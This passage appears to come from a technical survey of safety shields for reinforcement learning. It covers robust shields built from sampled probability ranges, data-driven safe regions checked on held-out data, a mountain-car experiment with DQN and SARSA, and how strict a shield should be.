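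The ranges come from trying every action in every state many times in a simulator. They are wide when there are few samples, especially for outcomes that have not occurred. At 95% confidence for a single outcome, the researchers' statistical method gives an upper bound of 31% on the probability of an outcome that never occurred in 10 trials. The bound falls to 0.37% after 1,000 trials and 0.018% after 20,000. It never reaches zero, so data alone cannot show that an outcome is impossible. The designer must either know which outcomes are possible or assume that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability.

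Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the ranges contain the true probabilities, every policy that obeys the shield meets the risk limit in the real environment. They also bound how much reward the best such policy can lose compared with the best safe policy. Under some technical conditions, this loss shrinks as the ranges become narrower.

They tested the shield on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and *Pac-Man*, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per action and state. The ranges were meant to contain all the true probabilities with 95% confidence. A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often earned high rewards, but frequently failed to meet the safety requirement when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shield always met the requirement when it could be built. With few samples it earned less reward, and in a slippery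 version of *Pac-Man* they could not build it because no policy was safe for all the probabilities in the ranges. With more samples, it earned nearly as much reward as a shield that used the true probabilities.

The method needs a simulator because it samples every action in every state, including dangerous actions that an agent should not try in the real world. If the simulator differs from the real system, the ranges describe the simulator, and more samples do not correct the difference.

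### Certifying a safe region from data

Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, estimate a region that plays the role of W. From every state in it, the controller must be able to stay inside for N steps with a probability of at least 1 − ε. For a single step, their shield allows an action a in state s if

(estimated probability of staying inside) − β · σ(s, a) ≥ 1 − ε.

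The number σ(s, a) is large where the data provide little information about the action, and β sets the size of the margin. The estimate depends on the transition probabilities being weighted sums of known features of the state and action.

A program that searches for a large safe region may pick one that looks safe partly by chance. The method therefore uses one set of data to find the region and a separate set to check it. If the region passes, the check is valid with a confidence the designer chooses in advance. This guarantee does not hold if the program keeps reusing the same data to update the shield.

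In the experiment, a car with a weak engine had to get out of a valley by rocking back and forth, without leaving a set range of positions and speeds. The researchers ran two learning algorithms, DQN and SARSA, 30 times each:

| Algorithm | Runs without any violation | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, no shield | 9 | 23 |
| DQN, shield | 30 | 28 |
| SARSA, no shield | 9 | 23 |
| SARSA, shield | 30 | 20 |

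The lower success rate with SARSA is consistent with the car's need for momentum to leave the valley, since the shield restricts the car near the edge of the safe region, where it would build that momentum. The better result with DQN shows that a margin does not always reduce performance.

The 30 safe runs are limited evidence of safety, because if 5% of runs were unsafe, all 30 would still be safe about one time in five. The researchers also set the size of the margin with a tuning parameter instead of deriving it from the confidence level in their theorem, so although the experiment shows that the shield works in this task, it does not test the theorem.

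The region also has to be small enough to compute. The program used a grid of 200 positions by 30 speeds, or 6,000 points, and tracking another quantity would multiply the number of points.

### When should a shield be stricter?

A designer who trusts the model and does not know the reward in advance has little reason to allow less than the maximally permissive strategy allows, since any further restriction might remove the best safe policy. Limited storage is a better reason to allow less, but usually only after training, when the designer knows which actions the policy needs.

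A stricter shield is better when the model may omit harmful outcomes and a failure would do much more harm than the lost reward. Suppose the extra actions it blocks would add g to the reward per run, but an error in the model makes them cause a failure with probability p and loss C. Blocking them is worthwhile when p · C exceeds g. In practice, p is hard to estimate because it depends on what the model leaves out. The designer can instead choose which errors the shield should tolerate, such as a stronger push or a wider range of probabilities, and compute the maximally permissive shield for a model that includes them. An engineer can then check why each action is blocked, and the agent can still take every action that the chosen tolerance permits.

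The designer can also start with a wide margin and reduce it as data accumulate, as the robust shield does when its ranges narrow. Training an agent with one shield and deploying it with a stricter one is riskier for performance, because the agent may have learned to rely on actions that the stricter shield blocks.

These methods tolerate errors up to a chosen size, but they do not balance the size of the margin against how much the shield interferes. Cano and colleagues call this tradeoff an open problem for shields that limit speed, acceleration and jerk. Their current shields treat a vehicle just below a limit the same as one far below it, as long as both can stay within the limits.
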